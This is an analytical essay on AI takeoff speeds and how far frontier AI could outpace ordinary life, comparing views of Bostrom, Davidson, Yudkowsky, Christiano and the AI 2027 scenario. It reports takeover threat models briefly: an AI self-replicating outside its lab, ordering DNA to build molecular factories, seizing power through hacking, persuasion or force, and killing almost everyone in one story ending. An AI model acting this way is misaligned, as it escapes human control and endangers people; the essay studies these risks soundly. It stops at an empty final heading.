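# How Far and How Long Frontier AI Could Run Ahead of Ordinary Life

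## What the gap is and how to measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves inside a small number of companies, and the improvements reach everyone else later. A company has to release a new model, other firms have to build it into products, and hospitals, schools and offices have to change how they work before daily life changes. People in the field call the most capable systems at any time "the frontier", and they disagree about how far it could get ahead of ordinary life. Could one laboratory have a system better than the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, while most people still have the same jobs, medical care and transport as today? If so, would that last weeks or decades?

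A mild version of this state already exists. In *The Overhang*, an issue of his newsletter on using AI, Ethan Mollick (2026) argued that models then on sale could do weeks of human work when a person guided them well, and that people were barely using what the models could do. In one of his trials, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned Zork, a 1977 text adventure game, into a three-dimensional action game. Mollick calls the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them the "capability overhang".

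OpenAI uses "capability overhang" for the gap between people who take advantage of its tools and everyone else. According to its paper *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), the typical power user uses about seven times as much advanced "thinking capability" as the typical user. This figure is a poor guide to how far ahead the frontier is, because OpenAI sells the product and the figure only compares users with one another. If a laboratory had a much stronger model that it had not released, neither Mollick's trials nor OpenAI's usage data would show the difference.

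### Two intervals

How far and for how long the frontier could run ahead depends mostly on how long it takes to get from human-level to superhuman AI, and how long it takes ordinary people to start using an ability once it exists in a laboratory.

Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work about as well as people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, uses nearly the same definition, requiring AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study of how suddenly advanced AI might arrive, sets a higher bar, under which AGI must be able to do virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson counts as cognitive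 any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that happens in the brain. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from one second to the next, so little besides the handiwork is excluded. A system could therefore meet RAND's definition well before it met Davidson's.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word familiar, does not count companies or the scientific community. He argues in the essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that although both can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He does think a network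 of computers could qualify.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman. Bostrom's book sorts the possibilities into three. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. (The scheme leaves a hole at weeks.) Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. His argument rests on a simple ratio:

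rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to grow once human-level AI attracted money and attention, and to grow faster once the AI did much of the work of improving itself. He expected the difficulty to fall, or at least not to rise much.

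The argument was controversial from the start. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets it out step by step, but its author was not persuaded. Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level system might improve very easily, for example by reading the whole internet or running on more hardware. One commenter on the guide objected that developers would surely have tried those things on the way to human level. The objection seems right about reading, at least. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the stock of high-quality public text at some point between 2026 and 2032, which would leave little to gain from that shortcut.

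Whether ordinary life falls behind depends on both the takeoff speed and the adoption lag, which is the time between an ability existing at the frontier and its ordinary use. A takeoff of a few days would outrun any adoption process anyone has seen, while one lasting a century would leave time for changes as large as electrification. In a moderate takeoff, lasting from a few months to several years, the outcome depends heavily on the adoption lag.

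Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that help to define this lag. Capability existence is the first time any system has a given ability, most likely inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when people have built the ability into widely used products or workflows. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI begins to have a measurable effect, at significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. The adoption lag is the time between the first two stages, and the third comes later still. Forecasters can seem to disagree when they are predicting different stages. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

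The whole process can take decades. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a chatbot is a shallow form of deployment, whereas the factory gains were a transformation. Sarma and colleagues warn against applying the electrical precedent directly to AI. Software can spread through the cloud almost at once, and a capable enough system might help arrange its own deployment.

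Davidson draws a related distinction between capability takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities grow, and impact takeoff, which is how fast its effects on the world grow. He measures capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI could readily automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Most organisations have other priorities, so AI could be able to readily automate half of all cognitive work while doing very little of it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Davidson wrote the study for, says in its summary that one limitation of his computer model is that it ignores lags between developing AI and deploying it.

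Davidson measures impact by growth in world output, for instance by how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two and the harder to forecast, since more things influence it. Output is also a late indicator, because economic signs of an ability may appear long after the ability itself. A shortage of buildings and machines can hold output down however much thinking AI supplies.

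Estimates of takeoff can't be compared directly when they cover different intervals. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's main measure starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and ends at 100%, roughly where Bostrom's begins. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, uses economic growth instead. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This definition includes adoption, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could not happen in a laboratory alone.

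Capability and adoption can each be fast or slow. Sarma and colleagues write that some people find quick progress inside laboratories with slow spread outside them particularly worrying, since outsiders would see little of the new abilities until someone decided to deploy them. Davidson also worries about concentration of power, because a faster takeoff gives AI progress less time to spread around the world and leaves fewer organisations holding the strongest systems.

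### Width and length

The gap is the distance between what the best AI can do and what ordinary life has absorbed. It has a width, which is how far behind ordinary life is, and a length, which is how long the gap lasts. Length is measured in calendar time. The natural unit for width is a year of progress, meaning the advance that took one calendar year before AI sped up research. The unit is crude, because no single scale captures how AI can be brilliant at one task and poor at the next, but it allows some arithmetic.

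A gap exists even when the frontier advances at a steady pace. If abilities take five years to reach ordinary use, ordinary life is always five years of progress behind. The table shows what happens to the gap during and after a burst of faster progress. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not a forecast. The frontier advances at 10 times the old pace for two years and then returns to the old pace, and adoption lags the frontier by either five years or two and a half.

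| Years since the burst began | Frontier (years of progress since the burst began) | Gap with a 5-year lag | Gap with a 2.5-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 23 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 23 | 16 |
| 4 | 22 | 23 | 7 |
| 5 | 23 | 23 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 24 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |

When the burst ends, the frontier has gained 20 years of progress. With the five-year lag, ordinary life is still using what the frontier could do three years before the burst began, so the gap is 23 years. It stays at 23 until year 5, because everything that reaches ordinary users up to then dates from before the burst. The products of the burst then arrive over the next two years, and by year 7 the gap is back to its normal five years. The episode lasts seven years, five of them after the frontier has slowed down.

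Halving the lag does surprisingly little to the peak, which falls from 23 years of progress to 20.5, or by about 11%. But the episode is over in 4.5 years instead of seven, a cut of about 36%. So in a short burst faster adoption shortens the gap far more than it narrows it. The general rule, for a lag of *L* years and a burst of *T* years at *k* times the old pace, is

peak width = *L* + (*k* − 1)*T*

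length = *L* + *T*

as long as the lag is at least as long as the burst. In the example the second term of the width is 18 years whatever the lag, because nobody outside the laboratory has received anything from the burst by the time it ends. A shorter burst does narrow the gap: if the frontier runs fast for one year instead of two, with the five-year lag, the peak drops to 14 and the episode lasts six years.

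If the burst outlasts the lag, the speed of adoption has much more influence on the gap's width. The peak is then *k* times *L*, because ordinary life trails by the amount the frontier gains during one lag. If the frontier runs at 10 times the old pace for 10 years, a five-year lag produces a peak gap of 50 years of progress. Halving the lag reduces the peak to 25 years of progress, but shortens the gap only from 15 years to 12.5. To judge whether faster adoption would help, we therefore need some idea of how long the burst will last.

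### If the lag is not fixed

The example assumes that the lag stays the same. Ordinary life would then have to absorb 20 years of progress in the two years between years 5 and 7, as fast as the laboratory produced it. Laboratories would have AI to help them go faster, but it is much less clear that planning offices, medical regulators and building firms could match that speed.

If they could not, the lag would grow. Davidson describes a scenario with a fast capability takeoff but a slow impact takeoff, because regulations, safety concerns and other bottlenecks keep advanced AI out of the economy and give way only over many decades. Sarma and colleagues list similar obstacles among the arguments for slow adoption, including liability, the difficulty of reorganising a workplace and the need for robots and infrastructure that take time to build. In the example, if ordinary life could never absorb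 more than two years of progress per calendar year, the gap would still peak at 23, but it would close by only one year of progress each year and return to normal 23 years after the burst began instead of seven.

The lag could also shrink. More advanced AI might be easier to adopt, because it needs less fitting to each workplace or can do the fitting itself. Davidson notes that impact takeoff would then be faster than capability takeoff. Suppose the abilities that exist at the end of the burst take one year to reach ordinary use instead of five. Ordinary life is still 23 years behind at the end of year 2. By the end of year 3 it is one year behind, having gained 23 years of progress in 12 months, more than twice the frontier's peak rate. In Davidson's extreme version, regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until an AGI whose goals conflict with people's suddenly takes power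 by force.

The lag also varies between fields. Davidson expects the speed of impact in each field to depend on how far regulation or scarce equipment holds AI back there. If programmers had a lag of one year in the original example and hospitals a lag of 15 (both figures again invented), programmers would fall at most 10 years of progress behind and get back to normal in three years. Hospitals would fall as much as 33 years behind and take 17 years to get back to normal.

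## The view that superhuman AI arrives before ordinary life has changed

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and that human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He called this process an "intelligence explosion".

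These premises alone don't guarantee the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow, because each machine might be a smaller improvement than the one before. If every round of redesign gained half as much as the previous round, the total gain would never exceed twice the first round's. Good also didn't establish how long a round would take, or how far weaker machines would already have changed the economy. Anyone who expects superhuman AI to arrive while the world still looks ordinary has to answer both questions.

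### Why progress might be sudden

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to answer the question about speed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by asking how much ability an AI would gain from using its own mental work to improve itself. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduces the idea with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942.

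A reactor's chain reaction depends on *k*, roughly the number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows exponentially if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

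Yudkowsky uses the reactor to distinguish how large the returns are from how soon they arrive, not to claim that AI resembles uranium. An AI that could improve only after someone built new chip factories would grow slowly even if the returns were large. One that could rewrite its own software, or rent or steal more computers, could use its gains to improve further almost at once.

Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities. In a "fizzle", the returns shrink so fast that a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one. In a "combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up, perhaps until output doubles every month to a year. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In an "explosion", a single system improves itself far faster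 than the rest of the world can grow.

Yudkowsky favours an intelligence explosion partly because of human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence does not seem to have become drastically harder to reach. He also thinks economic history is a poor guide to how fast AI could improve. People invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and an AI could do the equivalent of both. The point about economic history seems much stronger, because evolution is a loose guide to how hard engineers will find the next improvement, and Yudkowsky admits that his comparison is heavily simplified.

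Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008 and debated it again in person in 2011. Much of their disagreement is about how much difference a single AI could make. As Yudkowsky describes Hanson's view, any one system contributes only a tiny share of all progress in computer science, even when it is as able as a person. AI would therefore improve at the pace of the world economy, and the world would change along with it.

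In Yudkowsky's explosion, the AI barely needs the economy, and nobody has to license a product or retrain staff. The AI improves its software until it can predict how proteins fold, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It uses those proteins to build molecular factories, and the factories to build faster computers. One of these steps has already happened, with no explosion before or after it. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a narrow system, largely solved protein structure prediction, which Yudkowsky had expected a broadly superhuman AI to do.

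Weaker systems would still come first, and they might transform the economy before any intelligence explosion. In written exchanges with Paul Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky argued that regulation would largely prevent that. A cheaper house designed by an AI still needs planning permission, and an AI that can diagnose patients needs approval and someone to accept liability. A laboratory needs no such permission to use the same AI for its own research, so it might go through several generations of models while a regulator considers one. The argument is strongest for building and medicine, and much weaker for programming and a lot of other office work, where people can use a new model without waiting for a regulator to approve it.

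### AI 2027, stage by stage

The most detailed account of how this might happen is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and ends up with superintelligence. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind when the story begins. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement on the timing, sets out four milestones.

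A superhuman coder does the programming in AI research as well as the company's best programmer, but 30 times faster. The company can also run 30 times as many copies of it as it has researchers, using 5% of its computing power. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is, broadly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland require it to match the best human researcher at the whole job, again 30 times faster and with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers.

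A superintelligent AI researcher is better still. Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. A superintelligence has this kind of lead in every cognitive task, measured against the best and median professionals in each field.

At each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in how well software turns computing power into ability. A speed-up of 5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. They also estimate how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help if the number of researchers and the hardware stayed fixed.

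| Milestone | Median date (80% range) | Date in the story | Speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
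| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

To get from years of human work to dates, they let the speed-up rise from one milestone's value to the next. A simple version of the calculation reproduces their results. If people alone would need *Y* years, and the speed-up climbs exponentially from *m*₁ to *m*₂ as the work gets done, then

calendar time = *Y* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁)

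Going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher takes 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.30 years. The last stage takes about 0.16 years, despite representing 95 years of human work. Both match the medians from the full simulation. (The median date for superintelligence is a few months later than these figures would suggest, because the simulation includes some very slow outcomes.)

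The medians add up to 118 years of human work in about 13 months. The resulting gap would be smaller than 118 years of ordinary progress, which includes better hardware and a growing workforce, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's imaginary researchers get neither. Late in the process, they might achieve very little in one of their years.

The evidence for these speed-ups is thin. A superhuman coder might do the programming about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide which to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland list ways to use the extra programming capacity, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts, and guess a range for the speed-up from each. Multiplying these guesses gives 5.8, which they adjust to 5.

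The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected because it seemed too high. They settled on 25 after two other methods gave 26 and 24. Both of those methods rely on small surveys. One asked eight current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, whom the authors knew, how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best. I find it hard to see why anyone should trust the method for the coder if it fails so badly one step later.

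Outside forecasters they consulted expected slower progress, though not by an order of magnitude. Their median was about half a year from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, then a year to superintelligent AI researcher. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explained that the team made the takeoff forecast fairly late, when changing the story's timing would have taken a lot of work. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but was otherwise mostly an explanation of reasoning they already had. So the story and the forecast shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

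Kokotajlo and Lifland answer the most common objection, that whatever AI can't speed up will hold back everything else. According to this objection, if gathering human data takes 10% of researchers' time and gets no faster, research can never go more than 10 times faster. They reply that a better researcher also chooses better experiments. Someone who learns twice as much from each experiment makes twice the progress, even if running one takes as long as before.

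This reply matters for the gap because it applies to research but not to the rest of the economy. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI progress itself, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow the automation of the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If only the second kind applies, laboratories can reach superintelligence while most workplaces have barely changed.

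### What the public sees

In the story, the public starts close to the frontier. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026, when AI is making the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. By the end of that year, junior programmers struggle to find work, the stock market is up 30%, and 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington.

In the scenario, the gap opens in January 2027. OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, partly because the model might be able to copy itself and survive outside the company, and partly because the company would rather use it for research. Only about 200 OpenBrain researchers, 50 officials and a number of Chinese spies know what it can do. By March the company has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies. Algorithmic progress is four times as fast, slightly below the figure in the supplement. Overall progress only about doubles in speed, because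 roughly half of past progress came from more computing power. The public is still using versions of Agent-1.

In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers, and small teams make polished video games in a month. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. The public doesn't learn that Agent-4 exists until October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*.

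Daily life at that point is surprisingly normal. AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones. Unemployment has risen by one percentage point in a year and is well within its historical range.

The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running, and in November it has Agent-5, the superintelligent AI researcher. Senior politicians and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 by December, while everyone else gets apps that it designed. The public gets Agent-5 itself only by mid-2028, after it has become superintelligent in other fields too. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and switches to a safer but less capable design, which sets OpenBrain back a few months.

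In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called the timeline something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and the authors never presented these dates as their central forecast. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. A later start would not by itself narrow the gap, since the width depends on what happens after research speeds up.

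### Is AI research like mathematics?

More recent support for a fast takeoff comes from mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that he had until recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November 2026 he expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He defines superintelligence as AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a lower bar than Kokotajlo and Lifland's. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months, and then to make a great deal of progress in a single year.

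Patel gives some direct evidence that AI is already speeding up research, including an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. But AI's rapid improvement at mathematics changed his mind most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

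AI has been best at problems with a clear question and an answer that someone can check. Patel thinks this ability will matter more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept is often worth more to them than a settled conjecture. AI companies mostly want a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use one without knowing why it works. Patel thinks the last 15 years or so of progress in deep learning needed little new theory.

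His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes someone could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism. A system that never tired and knew all the related fields might have invented it sooner.

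The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), had already explained why success at proofs might not carry over to other work. Proving a statement is a different job from finding one worth proving. The possible statements that fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any of them in a microsecond, but could not identify the ones that mattered, would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out. By Ord's count, a good yes-or-no question contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it.

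Opening a new field is harder still. Ord points out that a mathematician could have explained curved or four-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet it took about two thousand years for anyone to think of either. He found very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open new fields, though he accepted that both abilities might arrive very swiftly. Part of the trouble is that nobody has a good test of whether a question is worth asking, so companies lack a good way to train models to ask such questions.

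Patel quotes Ord but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any of these abilities. If AI can do that in mathematics, where questions and concepts matter so much, then AI research should be easier, because the main question is already known, namely whether a change makes the model better.

This is a good reply, but Ord's counting argument applies to AI research too. There are far more possible changes to a training recipe than anyone could test. Checking a finished proof takes little computing power, but finding out whether an idea works in a very large model may mean training one. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect choosing experiments to be harder to automate than carrying them out. They give a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher is a scientific problem, which would take people between two and 15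 years without AI's help.

The transformer example is ambiguous for the same reason. Its pieces were available for two years, which suggests that a more persistent search would have found it sooner. But many capable people knew about the pieces and did not combine them, so picking the right combination may have been the hard part. People also easily overlook the other combinations that would have failed.

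### A wide gap that closes quickly

If this view is right, the gap could become enormous. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has AI that outperforms every human researcher while unemployment is still normal. But the gap might not last long, because holders of this view expect superintelligence to shorten the adoption lag by doing much of the work of adoption.

In the race ending, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones in 2028 and waive the usual rules there. Agent-5 directs construction workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, so factories don't have to wait for people to learn how Agent-5's designs work. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In Alexander's summary, most of the economy is automated by about 2029, roughly two years after OpenBrain first held back a model. The whole episode could be far shorter in Yudkowsky's version,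 in which labs fill protein orders in 72 hours.

How quickly the gap closes in *AI 2027* depends heavily on those zones. Governments create them because each fears losing an arms race, and without that fear they might keep the rules. Even in the story, new medicines arrive every week and then move through the American drug regulator at a pace that is unprecedented but "still excruciatingly slow". If a superintelligence respected such limits, some parts of life could lag for years. Ignoring them could close the gap disastrously, as in the race ending, where AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

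## The view that the world changes visibly before superhuman AI

Paul Christiano also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, but he has argued that the world will look very different by the time it happens. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that weaker systems would transform the economy first, so superintelligence would arrive when change was already very fast. Ordinary life would then follow the frontier fairly closely for most of the time before superintelligence, and offices and hospitals would have changed before any laboratory had superhuman AI.

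Proponents of this view argue that many people are trying to build powerful AI, and that a slightly worse version of nearly anything is easier to make, although it may be slower, more expensive or less reliable. So before anyone builds an AI that transforms the whole economy, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that can already transform most of it. The same reasoning applies to the system before that one, and so on back to the present. Competition also gives companies a reason to use each version, because a firm that holds back a useful system while it waits for a better one loses business to a rival that sells now.

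Christiano thinks the history of technology mostly fits this pattern. He names nuclear weapons as probably the best counterexample, but their sudden jump in power had special causes. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. He doubts that AI has a comparable gap.

### A test based on world output

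Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff turns the prediction into a test: a complete four-year doubling of world output has to end before the first one-year doubling begins. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output doubles in *n* years, average annual growth is 2^(1/*n*) − 1:

| Time for world output to double | Average annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
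| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

"Slow takeoff" is a misleading name. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, its fastest sustained growth on record. China's output grew by about 10% a year for three decades, doubling around every seven years. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the whole world grows almost twice as fast as China did, and some years later its growth reaches 100% a year. He describes a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

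Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* also describes the change in Davidson's model as continuous but steep, like the side of Mount Everest. In the model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years.

Christiano also claimed that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. The claim is true if the date of superintelligence is fixed, because a slow takeoff then puts more of the change before that date. But people who expect slow takeoffs usually expect superintelligence later, so they may expect the big effects later too. Christiano's version is the relevant one for the size of the gap, which depends on how much has changed by the time superhuman AI exists.

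Christiano wasn't certain of this view and gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Hanson and the many small improvements

Christiano's essay took up some of Robin Hanson's older arguments. In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that being good at many things depends mostly on having many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and much less on a few deep insights into how minds work. Different teams build different pieces, and a team that bought or copied the best ones would usually beat a team that tried to invent them all, just as a firm grows richer mainly by using things other firms worked out. On this view, no single project can get far ahead, and improvements reach customers as they appear because teams fund their work by selling them.

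The AI industry is more concentrated than Hanson's argument assumes. A handful of companies each train a very general model and keep their best methods secret. His argument still has some force because these companies buy their chips from others and hire from one another, but one company's internal model can now be better at a huge range of tasks than anything on sale.

Improvement can be sudden even when it is spread across many firms. Hanson himself has suggested that the world economy could switch from doubling about every 15 years to doubling in weeks or months, much as growth sped up after farming began and again with industry. Such a switch might well fail Christiano's test, even if no single firm caused it.

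### Yudkowsky's reply

In their written exchanges in 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line. He thought it was wrong to infer "slightly smaller effects" from "slightly worse AI", and used the reactor example again to explain why. A chain reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.999 dies out, but raising the factor to 1.001 makes it keep growing. If AI's ability to improve itself has a similar threshold, the last system below it might have very little effect on the world.

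Christiano answered in the essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the mediocre stage might last only a month. He argued that people went from being poor at improving minds to being just about able to build AI in some 10,000 years, which is almost no time by the standards of evolution.

Events favour Christiano here. AI has been speeding up AI research to some degree for much longer than a month, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied the effect from inside a company. There could still be a threshold ahead.

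They also disagreed about how often technology improves in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best go players, as an example. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of that jump, and that large jumps were possible in go because few people had put serious money into it. He expected engine strength to have improved much more smoothly in chess, where programmers had worked for decades. By this reasoning, progress in AI should now be among the smoothest of any field, because companies spend so much on it.

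In these exchanges, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI did win gold in 2025, which neither man had thought likely. The result favors Yudkowsky, but it is fairly weak evidence because his estimate was only about twice Christiano's.

The dispute most relevant to the gap was about regulation and delay. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep early systems out of much of the economy, so he thought Christiano's four-year doubling would require narrow conditions. Institutions would have to be competent enough to exploit every weak system, and AI would have to improve smoothly enough to give them several years to do it.

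Christiano had tried to answer the point about delay in 2018. He wrote that current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick, but AI in between will take an intermediate time. This is a good answer to delays that come from technical difficulty, such as fitting a model into a company's software, but a much weaker one to delays required by law. A five-year medical trial doesn't get shorter because a better AI designed the drug, unless the regulator changes the rules.

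Yet regulation doesn't support the case for a sudden jump in ability. If rules keep AI out of the economy, abilities could still improve by small steps without the gains showing up in economic output. Christiano would then be right that AI develops gradually but wrong about what everyone else sees, and the gap between frontier AI and ordinary life would become wide without any breakthrough.

### What output leaves out

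Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later lead author on *AI 2027*, had already objected to the test itself in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of output. Kokotajlo's main concern was the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how AI turns out. He argued that it could come before growth speeds up at all. An AI very good at hacking or persuasion could take power without first selling anything, and one used only for research inside its own company would add little to output while it designed its successor.

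He also thought people used "slow takeoff" as shorthand for several other things they hoped for, such as early accidents that serve as warnings, wide awareness of the risks and many competing AI projects. Growth figures don't settle whether any of these will happen, since there could be plenty of warnings while growth is normal, or none while it is rapid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, similarly separates forecasts of when an AI will have some ability, when it will affect the physical world and when the point of no return will come.

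Output can also understate a change in AI's abilities because of how statisticians measure output. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't help with. If the first half becomes 10 times cheaper, the same basket of purchases costs 55% of what it did, and real output rises about 1.8 times. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, output only doubles. The second price drop takes a far more capable AI, but the difference in output is small because the other half of the basket costs as much as before.

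Growth may also arrive late and suddenly. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for years without anyone noticing it in the total, because it starts small. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the AI part starts at 0.1% of world output and triples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year.

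| Year | AI's share of world output | Growth in world output over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 6 | 38% | 37% |
| 7 | 64% | 78% |
| 8 | 84% | 129% |

AI's growth rate never changes, but most of the visible change comes in the last four years. This economy only just passes Christiano's test, because its first four-year doubling ends about two months before its first one-year doubling begins. If AI's output multiplied by more than about 3.2 each year instead of three, the economy would fail the test, whatever the starting share.

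A commenter on the post put AI's actual growth at more than threefold a year, close to the boundary between "slow" and "fast" takeoff. The commenter gave a fast takeoff a 40–50% chance, nearly all of it in scenarios that would narrowly fail the test for a slow one, and gave a sudden leap from nowhere less than 10%. When such a small difference in growth decides which label applies, the label is little guide to how much warning people would get.

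### Does late 2026 fit the prediction?

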